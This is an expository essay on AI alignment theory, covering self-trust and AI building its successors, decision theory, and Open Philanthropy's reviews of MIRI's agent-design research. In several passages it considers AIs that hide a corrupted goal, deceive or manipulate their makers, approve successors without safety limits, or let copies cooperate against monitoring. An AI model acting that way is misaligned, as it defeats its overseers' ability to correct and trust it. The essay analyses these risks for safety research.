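Paul Christiano, who had helped prove the probabilistic result, doubted that self-improvement needed special attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay that Arbital reproduces, he imagines an agent A that shares human values and estimates things as well as people do. A is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B may be a new AI or a later version of A.

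A estimates the value of that outcome as it would any other quantity. If B shares A's goals, its existence will tend to be good, and A should be able to recognize this. A should also be able to recognize when B's goals differ, about as well as a person could, so it doesn't need a special principle for approving successors. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because they can't build one without good reasoning under logical uncertainty. If they don't solve it by then, he thinks they can probably leave it safely to a human-level AI.

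His account of self-trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't need the axiom that whatever a reasoner believes is true. A reasoner can treat its own judgements as it would a wise colleague's, as evidence that something else may outweigh. For example, if he learns that he gives 49 per cent to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 per cent", he changes his mind and believes the sentence. People don't have such an axiom either, and trust themselves only as far as they have found themselves reliable.

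He also considers the worry that the first AI might lack some valid way of reasoning, regard it as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. He thinks a good reasoner would adopt any way of reasoning that led to correct predictions, just as people changed their logic and mathematics to fit the facts.

The argument for formal methods also rests on how many changes an AI will make to itself. Suppose it makes a billion, and its makers will accept a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them corrupts its goals. If the failures are independent, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, which no amount of testing could confirm. With ten changes, each could carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

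Christiano thinks ten is a much better estimate. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply to a factor of about 13.8, by which time the AI is so much better at designing AI that the earlier safety work is out of date. The developers can batch small changes, and waiting until a batch is worth 30 per cent slows them down by less than a quarter. Related changes also tend to fail together, so the total risk needn't grow in proportion to the number of changes.

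He thinks the dangerous bugs are those that leave a system working almost exactly as intended but with a different goal, which the system then has a motive to hide. He expects these to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of the AI could watch a new one at work and check that its changes did what they were supposed to do. He grants that a cautious project might refuse risky improvements and fall behind its rivals, but thinks an AI with human-level reasoning could help with that too. The remaining reason for people to do the research in advance is to save time, and he guessed it would not save very much.

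### Replies to Christiano

Soares and Fallenstein concede part of this in a footnote, where they say that an AI that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They still wanted people to study reasoning about successors separately, because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on this case.

They are much more doubtful about delegation. A capable automated engineer could make good contributions to computer vision even if its own vision were poor, and people could tell whether the results were better. But it isn't safe to give any research problem to an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers. Even with an honest AI, people would have to know what they were asking for. Someone who understands probability theory can ask for better approximations to it. Before the theory existed, people could only have asked for good ways to revise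 their confidence, and would have had trouble recognising a good answer.

This reply is strongest for an AI that judges its successors without supervision, and weaker when people ask the AI for a definition or proof they can check themselves. Researchers could use AI this way to study tiling without trusting it to decide whether its own successor is safe.

Another reply, made by a defender of MIRI's work in an online exchange, uses Christiano's comparison with people. The defender considered a person who runs as software and sets out to make a billion changes to their own mind. The defender expected that person either to end up with very different values or to stop early because they couldn't be confident enough in each change. The only way the defender knew to get enough confidence was to use formally verified proofs for most of the changes. If Christiano is right that tens of changes are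 enough, stopping early isn't a problem, so the strength of this reply depends largely on whether his estimate is correct.

The weakest point in his argument, as applied to a pivotal act, is the assumption that A shares human values from the start, which a task AGI might not. If it cares only about finishing its job, it may correctly predict that a successor without any safety limits would finish sooner, and approve it for that reason. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the AI would be estimating the wrong thing. Its makers would have to get it to care about the limits as well. This is more a problem of specifying goals and getting the AI to accept correction than of self-reference, so a way around the Löbian obstacle wouldn't solve it.

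### AI systems that build their successors

Part of the then-hypothetical situation that Christiano and MIRI disagreed about has now arisen. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

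These figures are strong evidence that developers can use AI to build more capable AI without a theory of tiling. They are much weaker evidence about safety. People supervise Claude's work, so it isn't approving its successors on its own authority, and writing most of the code is quite different from deciding what goals the next model should have. This is roughly the arrangement Christiano had in mind, with people and existing systems checking each improvement. His argument will face a harder test when AI leads most of the work and the people in charge can no longer follow it.

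How people come to trust an AI has meanwhile become a more pressing question than how an AI trusts itself. Demski and colleagues thought the human version of the problem was perhaps more important. Demski has proposed studying it with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress by AI, and asking when one should trust the other. MATS, a research training programme, gives this as his direction for 2026 on its page *Abram Demski*. In a later MATS description, he hopes the work will eventually produce advice for people who build language models.

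### Whether an AI would refuse

An AI that can't tell whether a successor will share its goals might decline to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs capable of improving themselves would decline. Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, takes the usual reasons for people to fear a smarter AI and applies them to an AI that is considering building one.

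In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful one to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on. Giving the new AI a copy of the old one's goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two AIs are rivals, and the new one is stronger. The old AI could try to have both work towards a shared score, or rewrite itself instead of building a separate system. But Salib thinks AIs trying to align a more powerful system face mostly the same difficulties as people.

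He says that whether an AI would then hold back depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning the improved system. He expects AIs to recognise the danger well before they can remove it, because people have recognised it and still can't remove it. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race.

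If Salib is right, a failure to solve tiling would stop self-improvement rather than let an AI's goals drift. This would be safer, but it could be a problem for a team that needed a more capable AI for its pivotal act and had a less cautious rival. His argument also applies poorly to an AI that wants only to finish one job, since it may not care what its successor does afterwards. Anthropic's figures show no sign of the reluctance he predicts, but they aren't a good test, because people assign the work to Claude and decide what to do with the results.

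### Change that comes from learning

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the mathematicians behind logical induction, thinks people have misunderstood the problem of reflective stability. They take it to be about getting guarantees, or about ideal rationality, and feel free to drop it when the theorems disappoint them. He argues, without mentioning Löb's theorem, that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that gaining that much knowledge involves deep changes to the mind. Strong goal-directed forces then act on every part of it, so nothing stays the same unless something keeps it the same. He concludes that anyone who wants a property such as "this machine doesn't kill everyone" to last has to know what kinds of thing can last in such a mind.

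He gives the example of a program that constantly updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, while the updating rule itself seems to stay fixed. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this shows much, because a capable mind would soon do its real thinking in ways that the original rule no longer describes. If so, a ban on rewriting code wouldn't keep a task AGI stable, since learning would still change how it thinks.

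The argument is hard to assess. One reader said that the steps from new knowledge to deep change, and from deep change to strong forces acting on everything, weren't clear enough to analyse. Another doubted that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. The argument also depends on how much the AI has to learn. A task AGI that works on one engineering problem for a few months may change much less than a mind that goes on learning without limit, but no one can say how much less without knowing what the pivotal act is.

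Another participant thought mainstream alignment researchers were relying, often without saying so, on people continuing to control how an AI updates its goals and beliefs. He thought this could work as long as the AI keeps accepting correction as it learns. Its makers would then need that one property to be stable, even if the rest of the AI's thinking changed.

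## Decision theory

An agent that examines itself may also want to change how it makes decisions. For example, an agent that follows the standard theory of rational choice and looks far enough ahead will want to stop following it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) presented the study of decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human AI.

### Newcomb's problem

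The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

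Agents who take only box B get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Agents who take both get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only one box, since doing so would be strong evidence that the box is full.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects, which here means taking both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in box B. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A causal decision theorist can admit that people who take one box usually leave richer. She says that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that she would only have lost $1,000 by imitating them.

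Evidential decision theory does worse in another problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and usually gives them fatal cancer. An evidential decision theorist avoids smoking because it would be bad news about her arteries. She gives up a pleasure and is just as likely to have the lesion. (Some defenders of the theory reply that her craving has already given her the bad news, so she may as well smoke.)

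Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that would take one box and also smoke.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators will both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. The predictor has a good model of the agent's decision function, so her prediction and the agent's choice are linked in much the same way. The agent therefore compares taking only box B when it is probably full with taking both boxes when B is probably empty. The lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so the agent smokes.

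Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the rule to an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so two causal decision theorists get $1,000 each. Two functional decision theorists cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, because each knows that the same reasoning will produce both choices.

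The rule is harder to apply when the two agents are only somewhat alike. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and philosophers at Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asked how many other people's votes a voter should treat as depending on her own. Abram Demski said he would look at how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, including after setting aside some of what she knows, but he called part of this method ad hoc. Two AI systems trained by different companies would raise the same difficulty.

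### What a causal decision theorist would turn into

Suppose a causal decision theorist learns today that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor hasn't examined it yet. If it commits now to taking one box, it will cause the predictor to fill that box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent should make this commitment if it can. He means a commitment that turns the agent's later self into an automaton, which an AI that can edit its own code could make. Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively stable.

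The agent would have no such reason to commit to not smoking, since doing so wouldn't protect it from the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that the two problems are different.

MIRI's researchers think a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself as what they call "Son-of-CDT", rather than as a functional decision theorist. If the agent rewrites itself at seven in the morning, the new version takes account of predictions that people make from its code after seven. It ignores predictions they make from a copy they took at six, because nothing it does at seven can affect that copy. It would also cooperate with a twin copied from it after the change and defect against one copied before.

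A blackmailer could take advantage of this. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will harm the AI unless it pays him. He will release it only if he predicts that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after he gets the code and before he decides, but it treats a prediction based on the old code as outside its control, so it sees no benefit in becoming an agent that would refuse. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal decision theorist, or anything it would turn itself into, regards paying as its best option. A functional decision theorist would refuse, so the researcher would have no reason to threaten it.

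Yudkowsky made a similar argument about bargaining in a 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher. Two agents have to split $10. If one predictably rejects any share below $9.99, a causal decision theorist will accept the remaining cent. It doesn't think its willingness to give in influenced the other agent's policy, so it sees no reason to build a successor that would hold out for more.

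Cohen was not convinced. He asked how the other agent would decide which AIs count as the causal decision theorist's descendants, since almost any later AI might. Another participant pointed out that a successor could hide its history. So the exploitation Yudkowsky describes requires a rival that knows a lot about where the AI came from.

If he is right, though, an AI's makers can't count on the AI to fix a bad decision theory by thinking about it. AI safety researchers still disagree about this. One has compared decision theories to values, on which intelligent agents needn't converge. Another thought a lack of convergence very unlikely and expected agents to agree on much, though not everything. A sovereign that will bargain with other powerful agents indefinitely could lose a lot from even a partial failure to converge.

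### Counterfactuals and the reasons for the research

According to Bensinger, MIRI studied decision theory to fill gaps in people's own understanding, rather than to stop an AI from losing money to predictors in cases like these. He took the strange choices that follow from causal and evidential decision theory as a sign of those gaps. He thought it would be fine for an AI to acquire good reasoning without anyone designing it in, as long as its makers could still see whatever mattered for alignment.

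Bensinger listed counterfactuals among the confusing subjects. An agent plans by comparing what would happen if it took various actions, but it will take only one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it is logically impossible for it to do anything else in the same situation, just as it is impossible for 6288 and 1048 to add up to 7000.

Ordinary logic doesn't help a program evaluate actions it won't take, because a false statement implies every statement. Suppose a program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and will in fact take the five. Then "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the program takes the ten, it gets a million dollars". A badly designed program might prove the first statement and take the five because of it, which makes the statement true.

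MIRI's staff have also described the problem using a function f(a), which gives how good the world will be if the AI takes action a. The AI needs to find an a that makes f(a) large. A theory of logical uncertainty would help it search, while a decision theory would specify which f to use. Under causal decision theory, only the physical action changes, so f evaluates worlds in which one of two identical programs cooperates and the other defects. Under functional decision theory, the output of the AI's decision function changes everywhere that function appears. But this requires an account of what the world would be like if a mathematical function had a different output, and MIRI's researchers still disagreed about counterfactuals in 2021.

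Wei Dai described more modest aims in *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019). He hoped, among other things, to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy. He didn't expect people to solve decision theory so definitively that an AI wouldn't need to find and fix flaws in its own.

A commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to fix such flaws if people couldn't check that the AI had none. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that any definition might be flawed. He thought it would be easier to work out how to do philosophy well and have the AI do that, just as someone who wants to factor a large number should look for an algorithm before trying to do it by hand.

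Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and that running the procedure would probably take little computing power. But Dai and Yudkowsky were both thinking of an AI that would have to get philosophy right. A task AGI is meant to leave such questions to people, who will have time for them after the pivotal act.

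### What a task AGI might run into

In the 2018 discussion, Cohen gave better than 99 per cent odds that an aligned superintelligence would turn out well even if it followed causal decision theory. Yudkowsky disagreed about a sovereign but conceded most of the point for a first AGI with a limited job. He thought its makers could plausibly get away with causal decision theory if the AI thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and was not free to modify itself, so that the first two conditions would continue to hold.

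This is very strong evidence that MIRI's founder did not think a pivotal-act AI had to run functional decision theory. It also fits Jessica Taylor's suggestion that a task AGI might avoid some problems in decision theory.

How well the conditions work depends on what the AI encounters. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes "Newcomblike" problems as those in which other agents are similar to the decision-maker or can predict its reasoning with significant accuracy. Developers might well run several copies of a task AGI at once. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma are in conflict because each wants money for herself, but copies that all want the same machine designed are not. The copies might still fail to coordinate, but the developers can let them exchange messages or give each a separate part of the work.

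Predictors are harder to keep away, because the developers are predictors themselves. They can run the AI in a simulation of its job and give it real access only if it stays within its limits. An AI that uses functional decision theory would see a link between what it does in the real job and what the developers saw in the test, which might give it a reason to keep to the limits even if it didn't care about them. An AI that uses causal decision theory would regard the test as over, so it would not have this reason. But an AI that cares about the limits will keep to them under either theory, so its goals matter much more here than its decision theory.

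A threat could come from a person, from another AI or from an AI that the system only imagines. The system can refer human blackmailers to its operators. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the next AGI is still some months away, and a successful pivotal act will keep it from becoming a threat. The system might also imagine a distant superintelligence and reason about what it would demand. Dai has warned that simulating another agent for too long could weaken an AI's bargaining position by giving the other agent an incentive to commit to a hard bargain. Designers can prevent this if they can stop the AI from thinking about such agents at all.

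Whether developers can safely leave problems in decision theory unsolved depends on the pivotal act. An AI that has to outmanoeuvre the people who run rival projects must predict people who are trying to predict it, which is another reason to prefer an act that doesn't require the AI to model people.

Causal decision theory might be the safer choice for a limited system. If developers use one copy of an AI to check another's work, they don't want the two to be able to cooperate without communicating. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, allowed that people might prefer to build tools that don't identify with their algorithm, meaning tools that don't treat their own decision as determining what every copy does.

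Yudkowsky still thought that designers should understand the more advanced theory before they built an AI on the simpler one, so that they would know what to stop the AI from thinking about. He compared them to programmers choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust someone who understood quicksort and chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, but he would be less comfortable with someone who chose it because it was the best method they could understand.

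This is a good argument for designers to learn about copies, predictors and blackmail, but they can do that without a finished theory. In a later discussion, one participant accepted that people who think about AI should understand the basic points of decision theory, but saw no need to develop more elaborate theories. Another replied that intelligent people still disagree about the supposedly basic points and that nobody has stated them formally. Even so, designers who know that a situation is confusing may be able to keep their AI out of it before anyone resolves the confusion.

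### Whether planning raises the problem anyway

The case for requiring a theory is stronger if counterfactuals cause trouble in ordinary planning. MIRI's researchers think they might, because a real AI is embedded, meaning it is part of the world it plans about. A chess program can treat its next move as a free choice and calculate what follows, since nothing on the board depends on how the program works. A task AGI's plans depend on its own later decisions, so it has to reason about its own program, which it can't treat as a free choice in the same way.

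Garrabrant thought that an ideal reasoner should probably follow an updateless form of evidential decision theory, but that an embedded agent could cause a catastrophe by acting as if it were ideal. Demski hoped that better concepts would remove this paradox. He also doubted that realistic agents have a single starting set of beliefs from which to make updateless choices. If Garrabrant is right, a team could end up worse off by adopting the best available theory of ideal decisions.

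An AI that learns from experience may also depart from the textbook version of its decision theory. Demski considered an agent that learns about causes by experiment and meets the same predictor repeatedly. If the predictor is perfect, no experiment will show that the agent's choice doesn't cause the box to be full, so even a causal decision theorist may learn to take one box. If the predictor predicts the agent no better than the agent predicts itself, an evidential decision theorist will learn to take both. In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, objected that decision theory can't be separated from how an agent learns a model of the world.

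For someone training an AI, this makes the choice between the named theories less important and the details of learning more important. It offers little reassurance about a pivotal act, because the AI can't repeat the act until it learns what its actions cause. But most decisions in an engineering project are familiar choices about materials and tests, and programs already make such plans without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Nobody has shown that the remaining decisions, about the AI's own later behaviour, would go dangerously wrong.

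### What philosophers made of it

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey wrote that he was "pretty sure" MIRI had taken decision theory a very significant step forward as philosophy. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. He was puzzled that so few professional philosophers advocated for it, and attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication.

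In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz disputed the assumption that a choice is rational if people who make it end up better off. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, taking both is certain to get her $1,000 more than taking one. But for almost everyone who takes both, the million isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to take one box, while Schwarz thinks it is still rational to take both.

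William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made the objection more vivid in 2019. An agent must choose between a box called Left, which is free, and a box called Right, which costs a little money. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to choose Right, and she has left a note saying that she expected Right and put the bomb there. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left and be blown up, because agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thought it plainly irrational to choose certain death to avoid a small fee.

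Demski replied that the agent is like a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Taking Left is the better policy given the probabilities in the example. This reply works if a theory should evaluate policies from before the agent saw the note. It is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a rational choice depends on what the agent knows now, which is the point in dispute.

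MacAskill also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had confused two questions. Philosophers usually ask what makes an act rational, while someone building an AI asks what procedure it should follow. The forum essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* contains the same objection, along with the retort that its proponent is winning the argument by definition. Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, made the more basic objection that it was unclear what the new theories were, because nobody had stated them as precisely as causal and evidential decision theory.

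The idea has had some support. Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since the 1970s, came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was a sign of poor rationality, and developed a causal theory on which it is rational to take one box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated competition between agents that followed different theories, and reported that the functional ones did well. But such a result depends on which problems the agents face, and it can't settle whether doing well is the same as being rational.

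This disagreement may make little difference to how people should build an AI. A philosopher who accepts causal decision theory should want to build whatever has the best effects. If predictors will examine the AI after it is built, she should build one that takes one box. A critic of MIRI made this point in a discussion with Bensinger, but granted that the theories might still lead to different designs if an AI could cooperate with agents it has no causal contact with. A task AGI that thinks only about its immediate surroundings would not deal with such agents.

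## The case that the research would not apply: Open Philanthropy's reviews and learning from humans

A team building a task AGI could have a correct theory of ideal reasoning and still not know how to apply it to their machine. This was a serious worry at Open Philanthropy in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all in highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program can reason about programs like itself. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the external reviewers. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also reviewed the work for Open Philanthropy, with two advisers reviewing each written paper.

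Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who implemented a limited form of self-trust in a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. The paper's one outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

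That comparison concerns productivity rather than the importance of the problems. The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced world-changing AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The sample was also unusual, because Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff in order to learn what an extra researcher would contribute. No outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work, because it was still confidential.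 Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It then gave $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grants are weak evidence of what it thought of the theorems, since the first was partly a reward for MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem.

### What Soares expected

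In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the low-confidence predictions he had made before seeing the reviews. He gave a 60 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would think "Inductive Coherence" was "meh" and a 20 per cent chance of "good". For a paper on learning from delayed feedback, he gave "good" an 8 per cent chance. MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable and mostly in line with his predictions.

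If Soares expected lukewarm reviews whether or not the research was valuable, lukewarm reviews are only weak evidence against it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this but saw no better way to judge the work. One of Soares's predictions did fail. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but an outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main theorem in the paper on delayed feedback. The reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares admitted that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

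Soares also thought that neither paper was very compelling on its own. "Inductive Coherence" gives a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical connections, such as the fact that two statements can't both be true. The other paper gives a method for learning statistical patterns, such as how often a certain kind of statement is true. The simplest ways to do these two things conflicted, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. A reviewer who read only one of the papers had little chance of seeing this connection.

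### What he and the advisers disagreed about

One of the advisers raised a problem with "Inductive Coherence" that better exposition wouldn't have fixed. The paper guarantees that a reasoner will eventually recognise certain patterns, but such a reasoner may still be dangerously overconfident when it has to act. An AI that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it knows how unsure it is. Logical inductors pose much the same difficulty for a pivotal act.

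The adviser preferred research like that on Q-learning, a popular method by which a program learns to estimate the reward from each action. Researchers found that Q-learning systematically overestimates these rewards. They devised a correction, called double Q-learning, and later showed that it improved modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

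Another adviser doubted that future AI would run into the paradoxes of self-reference, because it would mostly use rules of thumb and turn to logic only when useful. Soares replied that if the rules of thumb approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. He also said that MIRI's only reason for studying agents that act on proofs was that logic was the main tool mathematicians had for describing what a program will do.

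Soares then conceded that people were unlikely, by default, to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought he differed from the advisers in being more pessimistic about aligning such a system without that understanding, and in thinking that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first.

If Soares was right that theory could influence the choice of design, it isn't enough to object that HRAD wouldn't apply to the AI that developers would otherwise have built. But his hope depended on MIRI's influence as well as its mathematics. A team with a deadline for its pivotal act would have needed the theory early enough to develop a different design and get it working in time.

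### Dewey's two estimates

Dewey quantified his doubts in 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. If HRAD research matured and people did relatively little other work on alignment, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for a reasonable amount of other alignment research, and considered that the figure that mattered for decisions.

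He also gave rough figures for two of his reasons, each with a question mark. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at 25 per cent, and the chance that other research was more promising at 75 per cent. These figures don't combine simply. If HRAD could help only when the other research was less promising, and the two questions were independent, the 20 per cent would fall to 5 per cent. He gave 10 per cent, so he seems to have thought HRAD might add something even where the other research did fairly well. He expected some parts of his write-up to be wrong but didn't know which.

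Dewey understood HRAD to aim for what he called a complete axiomatic description, a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning and that people choose because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came closest to HRAD, but neither seemed to have helped in these ways.

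He also saw a very wide gap between the theory and machine learning. Someone might correctly describe a neural network that learns to predict a sequence as a rough version of Solomonoff induction and still have no idea how the network works or when it will fail. Much of his 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the AI of 2017.

His third reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of HRAD. He accepted that this was partly because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But researchers had taken up other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values and how to build an AI that accepts correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. So an aversion to MIRI probably couldn't explain why HRAD in particular had so few supporters.

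Dewey had excused philosophers' neglect of MIRI's decision theory, but not this lack of interest, because the experts he trusted most on AI had examined HRAD and were mostly unconvinced.

### Bayes, Shannon and Q-learning

Soares thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful. It combines ideas that AI researchers already had, such as preferring simple explanations and searching a tree of possibilities, so people who know those ideas learn little from it. He offered the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing as better examples. The success of probability theory in AI suggested to him that AI is the kind of subject where basic theory is useful.

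Dewey agreed that basic science has an outstanding record, and he himself mentioned Maxwell and Einstein. But a list of famous successes leaves out the theories that led nowhere, so it is no guide to how likely the next theory is to succeed. Bayesian probability became useful to engineers without being a complete description of an AI. Its usefulness is better evidence for Soares's modest claim that some theory helps designers than for the idea that they need everything on MIRI's list.

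In a later discussion of HRAD, a participant who was apparently Vanessa Kosoy gave a more specific example of theory guiding practice. Q-learning provably converges on the right answer, but its original form is impractical for large problems. Deep Q-learning is practical because it uses a neural network. Its designers worked by analogy with the original, although nobody had a comparable proof for the new version. This partly answers Dewey's worry that approximations would lose whatever was good about the theory. Still, people could run the original Q-learning on small problems and see what went wrong, which is much harder to do with a logical inductor.

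### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey lowered his estimate to 10 per cent mainly because he preferred another approach, which he called learning to reason from humans. His account drew heavily on Christiano's writing but covered a wider range of methods. Developers usually train an AI to get good results and let it find its own way of deciding what to do. In learning to reason from humans, they would instead train the reasoning directly, so that it matched human examples or won human approval.

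If that worked, the AI could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Those steps could include good planning and the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they aren't sure which theory of rationality is correct. Developers would not have to settle every question in decision theory first, because the AI could handle the uncertainty roughly as a sensible person does.

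Dewey also wanted the AI to check with people more often and take fewer risks when it noticed that it was in an unfamiliar situation, couldn't predict the consequences of an action or doubted that people would approve. He didn't think this caution was many orders of magnitude harder to learn than what AI systems could already learn.

The AI would not have to imitate people perfectly. Christiano argued that even a very crude idea of what people want is enough to work out that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as a point inside "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". He thought an AI that started anywhere in the crater would ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which would gradually lead it to the right interpretation.

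The argument suits a task AGI better than a sovereign, because people are there to answer the questions. One commenter objected that learning from humans would not bring the risk of catastrophe near zero, and would not produce an AI that could create an ideal world. The second objection matters little for a task AGI, which leaves the long-run future to people.

A larger gap in the crater argument is that it shows an AI can easily learn what people would disapprove of, but not that the AI will care. An AI that picked up some other goal in training might know that its makers forbid manipulation and manipulate them anyway. Christiano allowed for something like this when he said that getting the underlying framework wrong was the more likely way to fail.

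Dewey gave three reasons for not being more confident. A very powerful system might be much harder to align if it learned its rules of reasoning than if somebody had specified them. There could also be problems that nobody had thought of. And some parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty or a "benign universal prior", might be necessary for reliability.

A benign universal prior is a starting point for prediction that simulated beings can't take over, as they might in Solomonoff induction. An AI that learns from people might need one because it has to extend their judgements to cases they never considered, and a hypothesis could match every judgement in its training and then give a harmful answer in a new case. Dewey thought it unlikely that the AI would need HRAD for this, but he saw this as the main way that parts of HRAD could become prerequisites for the approach he preferred.

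### Whether the alternative had an easier time

Wei Dai complained that the comparison was premature. Critics had written at least ten times as much online about MIRI's approach as about Christiano's, so Christiano's might seem better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Each reader might find one objection, decide it wasn't too bad and never hear about the others. Dai also noticed that Christiano seemed to have raised his estimate of the difficulty during 2016.

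Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and even included code. Dewey added that he found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, even though only Christiano was making them. After years of conversations about HRAD, Dewey still could not make more than a very basic case for it. Another commenter thought the stronger worry was that Christiano's ideas fit the habits of machine learning researchers so well that they might fail for reasons nobody in the field would notice.

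Dai made a similar point about the 2016 review, whose four technical advisers all either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach that used it. One reply was that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before changing his mind, and that almost nobody outside MIRI knew its work better. This is a reasonable defence of Christiano as a judge, but it doesn't show that the panel was balanced.

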